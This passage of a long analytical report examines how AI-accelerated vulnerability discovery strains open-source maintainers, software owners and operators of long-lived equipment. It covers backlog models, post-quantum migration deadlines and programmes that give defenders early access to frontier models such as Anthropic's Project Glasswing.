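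VulnCheck has better reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings prove real. KIberblick notes that this figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. The firms prioritize the most serious candidates, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The figure also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude's severity ratings are even less reliable. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

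The largest gap in the public record is what Anthropic's partners have repaired in their own products. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by May, and none of that work appears in the ledger. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one Firefox release, which shows that an owner with enough staff can repair its code quickly. But outsiders can't tell how typical Mozilla is, so the overall repair rate could be much higher than the open-source figures suggest.

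KIberblick, which runs a small AI audit service, agrees with VulnCheck that maintainers carry most of the burden. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects, and credits its practice of checking every finding before reporting it. The sample is small and KIberblick has an interest in the result, but the result suggests that maintainers can fix most of the flaws reported to them if the reports are few and well checked.

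None of these figures covers installation. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue. If a is the number of confirmed flaws that arrive each week and μ is the number a team can repair, the backlog changes each week by

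a − μ

As long as a stays above μ, the backlog keeps growing. It grows without limit only if flaws never run out, so Faghani also tracks U, the number of latent flaws left to find. Developers add to U and searchers take from it. In simplified form,

a = k × s × U

where s is the share of latent flaws that searchers used to find each week and k is how many times faster AI makes the search.

A hypothetical program has 1,000 latent flaws, and its developers add five more each week. Searchers find 0.5% of the latent flaws, or five, each week. The team can repair ten a week, so it has no backlog and could keep up with a search up to twice as fast. AI then makes the search eight times as fast. In the first week, searchers find 40 flaws and the team repairs ten, leaving a backlog of 30. The table shows this case and two variations. The numbers are invented, and the results are this reference's own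 calculations from the equations above.

| Case | New flaws a week | Repairs a week | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster search, same team | 5 | 10 | about 500, in week 49 | week 175 |
| Faster search, twice the repairs | 5 | 20 | about 180, in week 21 | week 51 |
| Faster search, more new code | 12 | 10 | no limit | never |

In the first case the backlog is temporary, though it lasts more than three years. As the faster search uses up the old flaws, new reports fall back toward five a week, the rate at which developers add flaws. In the third case the backlog never clears, because developers add flaws faster than the team can repair them. Faster search makes the backlog start sooner, but whether it ends depends on how fast developers add flaws.

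The first case is also less bad than its backlog suggests. In week 49 the program has about 750 flaws, 500 known and 250 latent, down from 1,000 at the start. Users are safer if attackers could have found those flaws anyway, but may be worse off if attackers couldn't have and the details leak before the flaws are fixed.

Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at triage, so urgent flaws may wait behind trivial ones. The paper's numerical results all come from simulated networks of 260 computer systems with made-up parameters, and Faghani presents them as a check on how the model behaves, not as measurements. One set of runs simulated a network with a few highly connected systems, in which AI made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling the repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from one system to another, gave 0.83, and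 the two together gave 0.62. The paper's abstract says segmentation can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in these runs faster repair lowered the risk score more.

Anthropic's real figures resemble either the early part of the first case or the third case. From May to November, it reported about 149 flaws a week to maintainers, who patched about 23 a week. The number reported but not known to be patched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. But these flaws are spread across 680 projects, an average of only seven or eight each. Some projects may have no backlog while others have more flaws than they can handle.

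Candidate flaws wait in a queue at Anthropic before they reach the maintainers' queues. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the company would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its early pace. By November, its unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to 32,900, which would take more than four years at the pace since May. Many will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but someone has to check them to find out which.

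### Maintainers under strain

The same few maintainers also receive reports from everyone else with a capable model. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that messages to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to about 70. In May, Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

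The curl project was receiving about ten reports a day in late October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and sorting them took most of the week. Ten days earlier, the project had published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release. Fixing the known flaws in three older versions took another 55 patches, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Stenberg reports in the same message that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop work on it in April 2027. He gives no reason, so their departure may be unrelated to AI. But if nobody takes over, no one will fix flaws found in the library after that.

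On 26 October curl stopped handling most security reports in private. People who find low- or medium-severity flaws must now post them on the project's public page, and only high and critical ones stay confidential. Stenberg hopes more people will help check the reports and the fixes. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which he calls unfortunate but unavoidable. The project can't ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses a CVE for a genuine one, the finder can appeal and another body may issue the CVE.

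Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for Google's Go programming language, taught new team members that they could ignore most messages from the public but never a vulnerability report. The finder was offering an insight that few people could have had and silence until the fix was ready, and maintainers owed the finder a quick reply and public credit in return. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda argues that the insight and the silence have lost most of their value now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. Maintainers lack the time to work out which reports are real, and a stranger's report does little to help with that.

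The part of the argument about secrecy depends on attackers having comparable models. Valsorda admits in a footnote that this was not quite true at the time of writing, but says he expected open models to catch up within one to three months. Until they do, keeping a hard-to-find flaw private still protects users. The argument is stronger for flaws that are easy to find. This agrees with Rescorla's formula, in which secrecy has little value once an attacker is almost certain to find the flaw independently.

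Other maintainers partly agreed. William Woodruff, who triages more than a dozen reports a week, finds that many describe real defects with no clear effect on users, and now leans away from coordinated disclosure. Frederik Braun replied that some reports still deserve special treatment, and Valsorda accepted this for very severe flaws and trusted finders. Avery Pennarun doubted that projects should redesign their rules around a temporary glut. If developers release software with fewer flaws, finding one will be hard again and a good report will regain its value. In the meantime, curl's compromise seems sensible because it keeps secret the flaws that would do the most harm if leaked.

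Anthropic has also loosened its rules. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that the company's OSS Scanner sends reports to projects that sign up without anyone reviewing them first, and that these reports carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. Professional testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. These results are far better than curl's, perhaps because the testers saw only the findings rated most serious, and perhaps because curl's maintainers define a vulnerability more strictly. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports, so it is of least use to the projects with the longest queues.

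### Adding capacity

Funding for open-source security has increased, but not all of it pays for people. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it has also given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for more searching and for draft patches, but not for the time a volunteer spends deciding whether a patch is right.

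Industry groups announced at least five repair projects within about two months in mid-2026, and in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports and patches. The largest industry project is Lightwell, run by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. The companies say they have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October they had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. That is about one flaw for every 50 engineers, so the headcount is a poor guide to how much has been repaired.

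Lightwell's more useful contribution may be backporting, which means adapting a fix to an older version that customers still run. Many businesses can't move to the newest version of a library without breaking something else. A backport lets them fix the flaw without changing the rest of the program. The full service is available only to selected paying customers, and others benefit only if the original project adopts the fix.

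AI can also write the patches. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by the same date. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The company doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many of the patches held up. Even so, the difference suggests that writing the fix is often not the slowest step.

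Somebody still has to review an AI-written patch. Stenberg saw a steep rise in code changes made with AI and suspected that some contributors didn't understand what they were submitting. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. Stenberg has also noticed that as soon as curl publishes a fix, people use AI to look for mistakes in it and for similar flaws nearby. A hasty patch can therefore lead to several new reports.

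### 100,000 CVEs and the cost to owners

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That is about 315 a day, compared with 132 in 2025. Counts vary with the source and the cut-off date, and VulnCheck counted 93,450 in its review of 9 November. The total is only a rough measure of repair work, because some projects fix flaws without requesting a CVE and some CVEs describe problems that almost no user will meet.

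Each owner also has a queue of flaws to fix. Jacobs and colleagues cite a median repair rate of 15.5% of open flaws a month. At that rate, if 1,000 relevant flaws arrive each month, a company's backlog levels off at about 6,450, counted before each month's repairs. If arrivals double, the backlog still has a limit, unlike in Faghani's worst case. It levels off at about 12,900, but only if the company can also double the number of repairs it makes each month.

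Patching flaws takes staff. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to a CNBC report that Hendrix and Faler cite. At a hypothetical $150,000 a year per contractor, the annual bill would be $150 million. Smaller banks may not have that option. Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models were finding flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

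### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations suffered outages. Microsoft's email failed in more than 70 countries. The Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide, and customers of at least five banks had trouble reaching their accounts. United Airlines, Apple, the software company Workday and a classified network at the NSA also had failures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that all the organisations ruled out a hack. Their explanations included a network upgrade, a router and a software release, according to Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*.

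Many people suspect that hurried security patches caused some of the recent tech outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that sources at Wall Street banks and the NSA had told Congress this. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was causing short-term disruption. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It adds that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

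This is second-hand testimony and expert opinion, and doesn't establish the cause of any particular outage. For that, an organisation would have to publish which change failed and whether it was meant to fix a security flaw. A network upgrade or a faulty router may have had nothing to do with a security flaw. Large systems also failed before 2026, and a few outages can fall close together by chance. Hurried patching is a plausible but so far unconfirmed cause of some of these outages.

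If hurried patches fail more often, owners have a reason to wait longer before installing them. In the earlier example, where an owner weighed the risk of a bad patch against the risk of an attack, the best day to install was a little after day 10. Doubling the chance of a bad patch moves it to about day 14. But attackers broke into hundreds of PaperCut servers less than a week after the advisory.

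## Equipment that stays in service for decades

The owner of a hospital scanner or a water pump may have to wait for a technician or a plant shutdown to install a patch, while the owner of an office computer can usually choose the week. Once the maker drops support, there may be no more patches. This equipment also lasts much longer than an office computer, so more generations of AI models will search its software for flaws.

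### Service lives and updates

| Equipment | Time in service | How a fix usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial controllers | 10 to 15 years | An engineer installs it, often during a planned shutdown |
| Medical devices | 10 to 30 years | The maker tests it, then hospital staff or a technician install it |
| Cars in the US | 12.8 years old on average | A dealer installs it, or the car downloads it |
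| Routers and firewalls | Often longer than the maker's support | The owner downloads it and restarts the device |
| Satellites | 15 years or more | The operator sends it by radio |

The figure for controllers comes from NIST's industrial security guide, which lists a lifetime of only three to five years for office computers. The range for medical devices comes from a 2022 FBI warning. S&P Global Mobility, which tracks vehicle registrations, calculated the average age of American cars and light trucks in 2025. It counted only vehicles still on the road, so many will last far longer than the average. The newest GPS satellites are designed to last 15 years, and some earlier ones, designed for seven and a half, have worked for more than 20.

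Software support often ends before the equipment is retired. Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, generally ends support five years after it stops selling a product. An owner who buys a router on the last day of sale and keeps it for 12 years will run it without support for seven.

### What delays a repair

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that many operators of water systems and factories are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a system can interrupt a service people depend on. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a scan for flaws may stop a machine. Operators may therefore wait until the next shutdown to look for flaws and fix them.

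Updating a medical device's software can be dangerous. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott. Each patient had to visit a clinic to get it. In Abbott's earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, updating every pacemaker would have disabled about 14. Nobody knew of any attack on a patient. Doctors and patients had to weigh the small known risk of updating against the risk of an attack, which nobody could measure.

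Safety rules cause some of the delay, though less than people often assume. The FDA says it does not usually need to review a change that only strengthens a medical device's security, but the maker still has to test the change. An update that affects an approved part of a car may first need the authorities' agreement under UN rules that many countries apply.

Other repairs wait because nobody is responsible for the code. In 2019 the FDA warned of 11 flaws in IPnet, a networking component inside some medical devices and industrial equipment. It said the original vendor might no longer support IPnet, but that some manufacturers had licences to keep using it without support. A hospital could therefore have a device whose manufacturer is still in business but whose networking code nobody maintains.

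Even a large company can lose the means to repair old code. When Microsoft patched its 17-year-old Equation Editor in 2017, the security company 0patch found signs that somebody had edited the compiled program by hand, which suggests that Microsoft no longer had usable source code. Microsoft removed the program two months later. The maker of a pump controller can't remove old code as easily, because the pump needs it to run.

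Sometimes developers repair a flaw in the main copy of the code, where they prepare future releases, but never backport the fix to the version people use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca, which sells security tools, searched open-source projects for missing backports. He told Bressers (2026) in the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that the results were "in the thousands", but did not say how many he had confirmed.

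The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, he said, because the change often cited a security advisory. But only they know which old versions they still support, and backporting is manual work that small projects neglect. Some had set up a label to trigger backports automatically and then never used it. Attackers can read the fix in the project's public history, while users of the latest release have no patched version to install. Device makers are especially likely to be left without the fix, because they tend to build on one release and stay with it for years.

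### AI and industrial controllers

Old controllers, like other products with few users, have been partly protected by their obscurity. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported a test of whether frontier AI weakens this protection. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an existing exploit for one controller to a different controller model from the same maker. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended with the device permanently disabled. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) notes that water utilities use such controllers.

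Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, judged the situation "not disastrous just yet". That seems fair, because the researchers started from a working exploit and did not gain reliable control of the second device. But disabling a controller might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump.

A month later Frenos, another company that sells industrial security, published a test of how well ten unnamed models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin reports that three produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. The models received information about the targets and did not have to carry out the plans, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a real attack would work. Frenos used simple tools to guide the models and thinks better tools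 would have raised the scores.

Both companies benefit from concern about industrial attacks, but their results are consistent with the falling cost of exploits for ordinary software. Controller owners are also far less able to respond quickly.

### Replacing cryptography by a deadline

The move to post-quantum cryptography is the best-documented attempt to replace a technology inside equipment before it fails. Governments have set dates for it, and the dates differ by the kind of system:

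| Who must act | Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| US civilian agencies, for their most important systems | End of 2030 | Replace the methods that set up encryption keys |
| The same agencies and systems | End of 2031 | Replace digital signatures |
| US civilian agencies, for other systems | 2035 | Complete the move |
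| British organisations | 2028 | Finish the inventory and plan |
| British organisations | 1 January 2031 | Finish the highest-priority work |
| British organisations | 2035 | Complete the move |
| EU member states | End of 2026 | Start national plans |
| EU member states | End of 2030 | Move high-risk uses |
| EU member states | End of 2035 | Move medium-risk uses, and as many others as feasible |

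The 2027 purchasing date comes from the NSA's list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The 2030 and 2031 dates are in an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Two days later, the White House budget office told agencies how to carry it out in a memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Agencies had 120 days to submit plans and must remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, MeriTalk reports. The British dates are targets from the NCSC, which confirmed the 2031 date in December (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*). The EU's dates come from a roadmap that member states agreed in June 2025.

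NIST has proposed matching dates for phasing out the old algorithms. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), would discourage signatures with 2,048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and forbid all RSA signatures after 2035. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed it as a draft in August 2026, though the budget office already tells agencies to plan around it.

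The executive order puts key exchange first because attackers can record messages now and decrypt them later, whereas a forged signature is useful only against a device that still accepts it. Long-lived devices may need their signatures handled first, because their owners can often update the encryption but not a signature check fixed in hardware.

Adoption so far has followed the same divide. Post-quantum encryption reached about 70% of British internet traffic mostly because browsers and large websites updated themselves. According to ISC2, Microsoft added post-quantum support to Windows through ordinary updates in November 2025, about 15 months after NIST published its first post-quantum standards. Certificates, the signed files that prove a website's or device's identity, have hardly changed. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), Shachar Hirshberg, head of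 the security company Artemis, says 95% of the certificates it sees at its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. This figure covers only one vendor's customers, but the contrast is too large for the choice of sample to fully explain.

Supply is another limit. US agencies can buy only cryptographic products that a government programme has certified, and by September 2026 only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). The think tank has long campaigned for the move to post-quantum cryptography but doubts that anyone can rush it. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, an organisation can't issue new certificates until it has set up the authority that signs them.

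In 2024 the White House estimated that moving civilian agencies' priority systems to the new algorithms would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems and predates the order that brought the main deadlines forward. Part of the cost is for replacing equipment that can't run the new algorithms. Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, told gHale that every organisation has such devices, from firewalls to badge readers, and that most have not budgeted to replace them.

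Earlier replacements of cryptographic methods took longer than governments now allow for the move to post-quantum standards. NIST approved the encryption standard AES in 2001 but let agencies keep encrypting with its predecessor, Triple DES, until the end of 2023. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, but NIST's final date for removing it is the end of 2030. The first post-quantum standards came out in August 2024, so if the move to them takes 22 years, as the move from Triple DES did, it will finish in 2046. Most people switched sooner than these official end dates suggest, since the main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017. The systems that took longest were largely old ones that nobody had a strong reason to change.

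### What software owners can copy

The NSA's first instruction is to inventory where an organisation uses cryptography. US agencies are also due to publish guidance by March 2027 on a standard list of the cryptography inside a product, which software could check automatically. Such a list shows an owner what to replace, because the algorithms at risk are already known. A list of software components helps an owner find every affected device after somebody announces a flaw in IPnet, but it can't show which component has a flaw that nobody has found.

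Owners can also rank equipment by how long it will stay in use, much as they can use Mosca's inequality to rank secrets by how long they must be kept. This works fairly well for software because nobody has to predict which flaw will appear. But the ranking relies on planned retirement dates, and owners often keep equipment long past them.

Cryptographers also try to design systems so that one algorithm can replace another, which NIST (2025) calls crypto agility. This is possible because each algorithm does a narrow task. Signature algorithms, for example, all take a message and return a signature, so a program can switch between them if its designers planned for it. Most software has no interchangeable substitute. A replacement for a pump controller's program would have to reproduce 15 years of adjustments, some of which nobody wrote down. A maker can still separate the part that connects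 to the network from the part that runs the pump, so that the owner can replace only the networked part.

Even in cryptography, a replacement may be too large for existing systems. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, reports that a signature takes 384 bytes with a common form of RSA and 2,420 bytes with one of the new standards, and warns of trouble for GPS and for messages between vehicles. At the 50 bits a second of the oldest civilian GPS signal, the RSA signature would take about a minute to send and the new one almost six and a half minutes. The new methods may also need replacing. Otto reports that after publishing its November work on lattices, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the standards over the long run, though the work poses no practical threat. The NSA's advice to buy equipment with spare memory and processing power is a hedge against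 having to replace the new methods.

Purchasing rules are probably the strongest tool governments have used, because they stop old equipment from accumulating. From January, sellers to US national security systems will need to offer an approved algorithm, which the buyer can verify by checking a certificate. The executive order gives regulators until 19 December to propose a rule that would require many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. No buyer can write a similar rule against latent flaws, because no test can show that a product has none. A contract can instead specify things the buyer can check, such as a support date, a maximum repair time or the use of a memory-safe language for new code.

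The comparison with replacing RSA is weakest here, because an agency that abandons RSA can choose from a list of approved methods, whereas an owner who abandons a flawed controller can only buy another one, with different code and an unknown number of flaws. A deadline to replace all old software would therefore force a lot of spending for an uncertain gain, and could cause outages if owners rushed.

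### Equipment that nobody can repair

Isolating equipment is often the quickest remedy. CISA has reported a significant rise in attackers targeting controllers at water utilities and urges owners to take exposed ones off the internet as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. The flaws remain, but fewer attackers can reach them. The utility also loses remote access, so an engineer may have to drive to each site, which gives staff a reason to reconnect the equipment later. Isolation doesn't work for a router or a navigation satellite, which must communicate to be useful.

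When equipment has to stay connected but can't be upgraded, the NSA's last recommended step is to monitor it for the weak cryptography that remains. Monitoring works well in principle on controllers, which tend to send the same few commands all day, so an odd one stands out. Water Online's *Who's Watching The PLCs?* describes affordable monitoring for utilities without full-time security staff, but these utilities struggle to have someone available to answer an alarm. The PaperCut attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Paul Shaver, who leads industrial security at the company Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already map a network without necessarily setting off alerts.

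The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to reduce the number of unsupported devices. It requires makers to fix vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the product has a shorter life. Makers must tell buyers when support will end, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years. Most of these duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

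The Act is likely to help buyers of new routers and controllers more than people who already own them, because products sold before that date are mostly exempt unless the maker changes them substantially. It also doesn't cover medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, and it can't make a bankrupt company write patches. A maker might argue that five years of support is enough for a device that customers keep for 20, and regulators will have to decide how strictly to read "expected" use.

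Buyers sometimes have an independent party hold the source code in escrow and release it to them if the maker goes bankrupt. The code alone may be of little use, because a new team also needs the tools that turn it into a working program, someone who understands the code, and the key that signs updates, since the device will reject any update without it. Even with all of these, few small utilities could use the code, so escrow makes more sense for a group of owners who can share the cost of a maintenance company. The EU Act encourages makers to release source code when support ends but does not require it.

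The last remedy is to force owners to retire the equipment. In February 2026 CISA ordered this for edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that connect federal civilian agencies' networks to the outside. State-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to enter networks and stay there, according to a fact sheet by US agencies and Britain's NCSC. The order gave agencies three months to list their devices and one year to remove those whose support had already ended. They have 18 months to remove all the unsupported devices they identify, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The deadlines span 24 months, according to GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

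This rule is easier to enforce than one based on flaws, because the maker publishes the date support ends. It suits routers, which are exposed, fairly cheap and available from several makers. If a hospital had to discard a working scanner under the same rule, it might treat fewer patients, and that could harm patients more than an attacker was likely to. The rule also lets a company create demand for its new product by ending support for the old one, though a guaranteed support period limits the incentive to do so.

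### Buying a device for 20 years

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a water utility needs a controller until 2046. One controller costs $10,000 and comes with five years of support. Another costs $22,000 and comes with 20 years. Installing either one costs $5,000. A successful attack would cost $400,000, and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year while the controller has support and a 0.5% chance each year afterwards. Isolating the controller would cut these chances by 90% but cost $1,200 a year in extra site visits.

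| Choice | Purchase and installation | Isolation | Expected loss from attacks | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, always connected | $15,000 | none | $32,000 | $47,000 |
| Cheap model, isolated after year 5 | $15,000 | $18,000 | $5,000 | $38,000 |
| Cheap model, replaced every 5 years | $60,000 | none | $8,000 | $68,000 |
| Model with 20 years of support | $27,000 | none | $8,000 | $35,000 |

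The cheap model has the lowest price, but the only worse buy is replacing it every five years. Long support costs slightly less than isolation in the table, but modest changes in the assumptions can remove that advantage. If the utility discounts future costs at 4% a year, isolation costs about $29,600 and long support $32,400. A 30% chance that the maker of the better model fails after ten years, forcing the utility to isolate it then, would also erase the difference.

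The choice is clearer if the controller has to stay connected. Long support is then better than the cheap controller if the yearly chance of an attack on an unsupported controller is above 0.3%, three times the chance with support. The utility can't measure that chance in 2026, but has reason to expect it to rise, because the code would stay the same from 2031 to 2046 while attackers' AI models improved.

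The calculation assumes that 20 years of updates will remain trustworthy. A controller that checks them with RSA alone would still be in use 11 years after NIST's draft would forbid RSA signatures. The utility should therefore insist on a quantum-resistant signature check at purchase. The NSA already approves some quantum-resistant schemes for signing firmware that do not depend on lattices. The utility should also ask for a separately replaceable network module and, before signing the contract, test that the pump keeps running with the network cable unplugged.

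## Giving defenders the strongest models first

A water utility can do little to speed up the repair of a pump controller, but an AI developer can help the controller's maker start earlier by letting selected defenders audit software with a new model before its general release. By the exposed-time formula, a flaw that defenders find on the first day and repair within this head start is never exposed to attack. If the repair takes longer than the head start, the flaw is exposed for the extra time.

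### Where the idea came from

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for a middle course between publishing an AI model and keeping it private. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface. It can then choose the users, limit what they do, watch for misuse and withdraw access. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, gives up these controls permanently. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 through an interface in 2020.

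Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also proposed giving defenders priority. Under what it called "differential access", developers would promote wide use of low-risk abilities, vet the users of riskier ones, and withhold the most dangerous by default. A few trusted defenders would still get access to the withheld abilities, because attackers may later obtain the same ones elsewhere.

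### Anthropic's programmes

Project Glasswing was the first large test of the idea. In April 2026, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

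At least some partners made quick use of the time. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May update.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

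In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models, relying on broad blocking. Fable 5 passes some high-risk security requests to a weaker model, and an Anthropic manager said this would also catch some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

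Since August, Anthropic has also offered business customers scans of their code by Mythos 5, without direct access to the model. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, because a customer who never gives the model instructions can't steer it toward an attack.

On 6 October the company opened applications for direct access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

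| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

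Glasswing's members move to the top tier. Applicants have to prove their identity and say how they will use the model, and organisations that want the higher tiers need stronger security and evidence of their work. Anthropic normally logs what approved users do so it can look for misuse. Six months after the launch, independent researchers could apply to use models that were first given to about 50 chosen organisations.

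Two days later, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the free service that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had too few people to check every finding. Projects must apply, and Anthropic favours established ones that matter to infrastructure and users' security. It usually turns away new ones.

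### OpenAI, Google and governments

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios reports that OpenAI vets researchers and organisations, and by June was giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions so they could hunt for bugs and study malware. In November, OpenAI gave a small group of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, the model that helped find 81 flaws in Firefox.

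Google, a Glasswing partner, has also built agents that do defensive work. One, Big Sleep, reported previously unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024, as Lbath and colleagues note. Another, CodeMender, writes patches. When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, it said the agent had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. Software owners benefit from this work without needing access to Google's models, but Google chooses which code to examine.

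US officials help Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. British and American government institutes test how good new models are at hacking. According to Poireault, the US programme Gold Eagle is meant to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws and coordinates patches, with the Treasury, the Department of Defense and CISA taking part.

### How long the head start lasts

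Defenders lose their head start when attackers can use a comparable model without the developer's controls. The simplest way this could happen is if somebody published such a model's weights.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated this delay in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short security tasks and in longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

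In the longer test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which puts the gap at just under seven months. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Overall, AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

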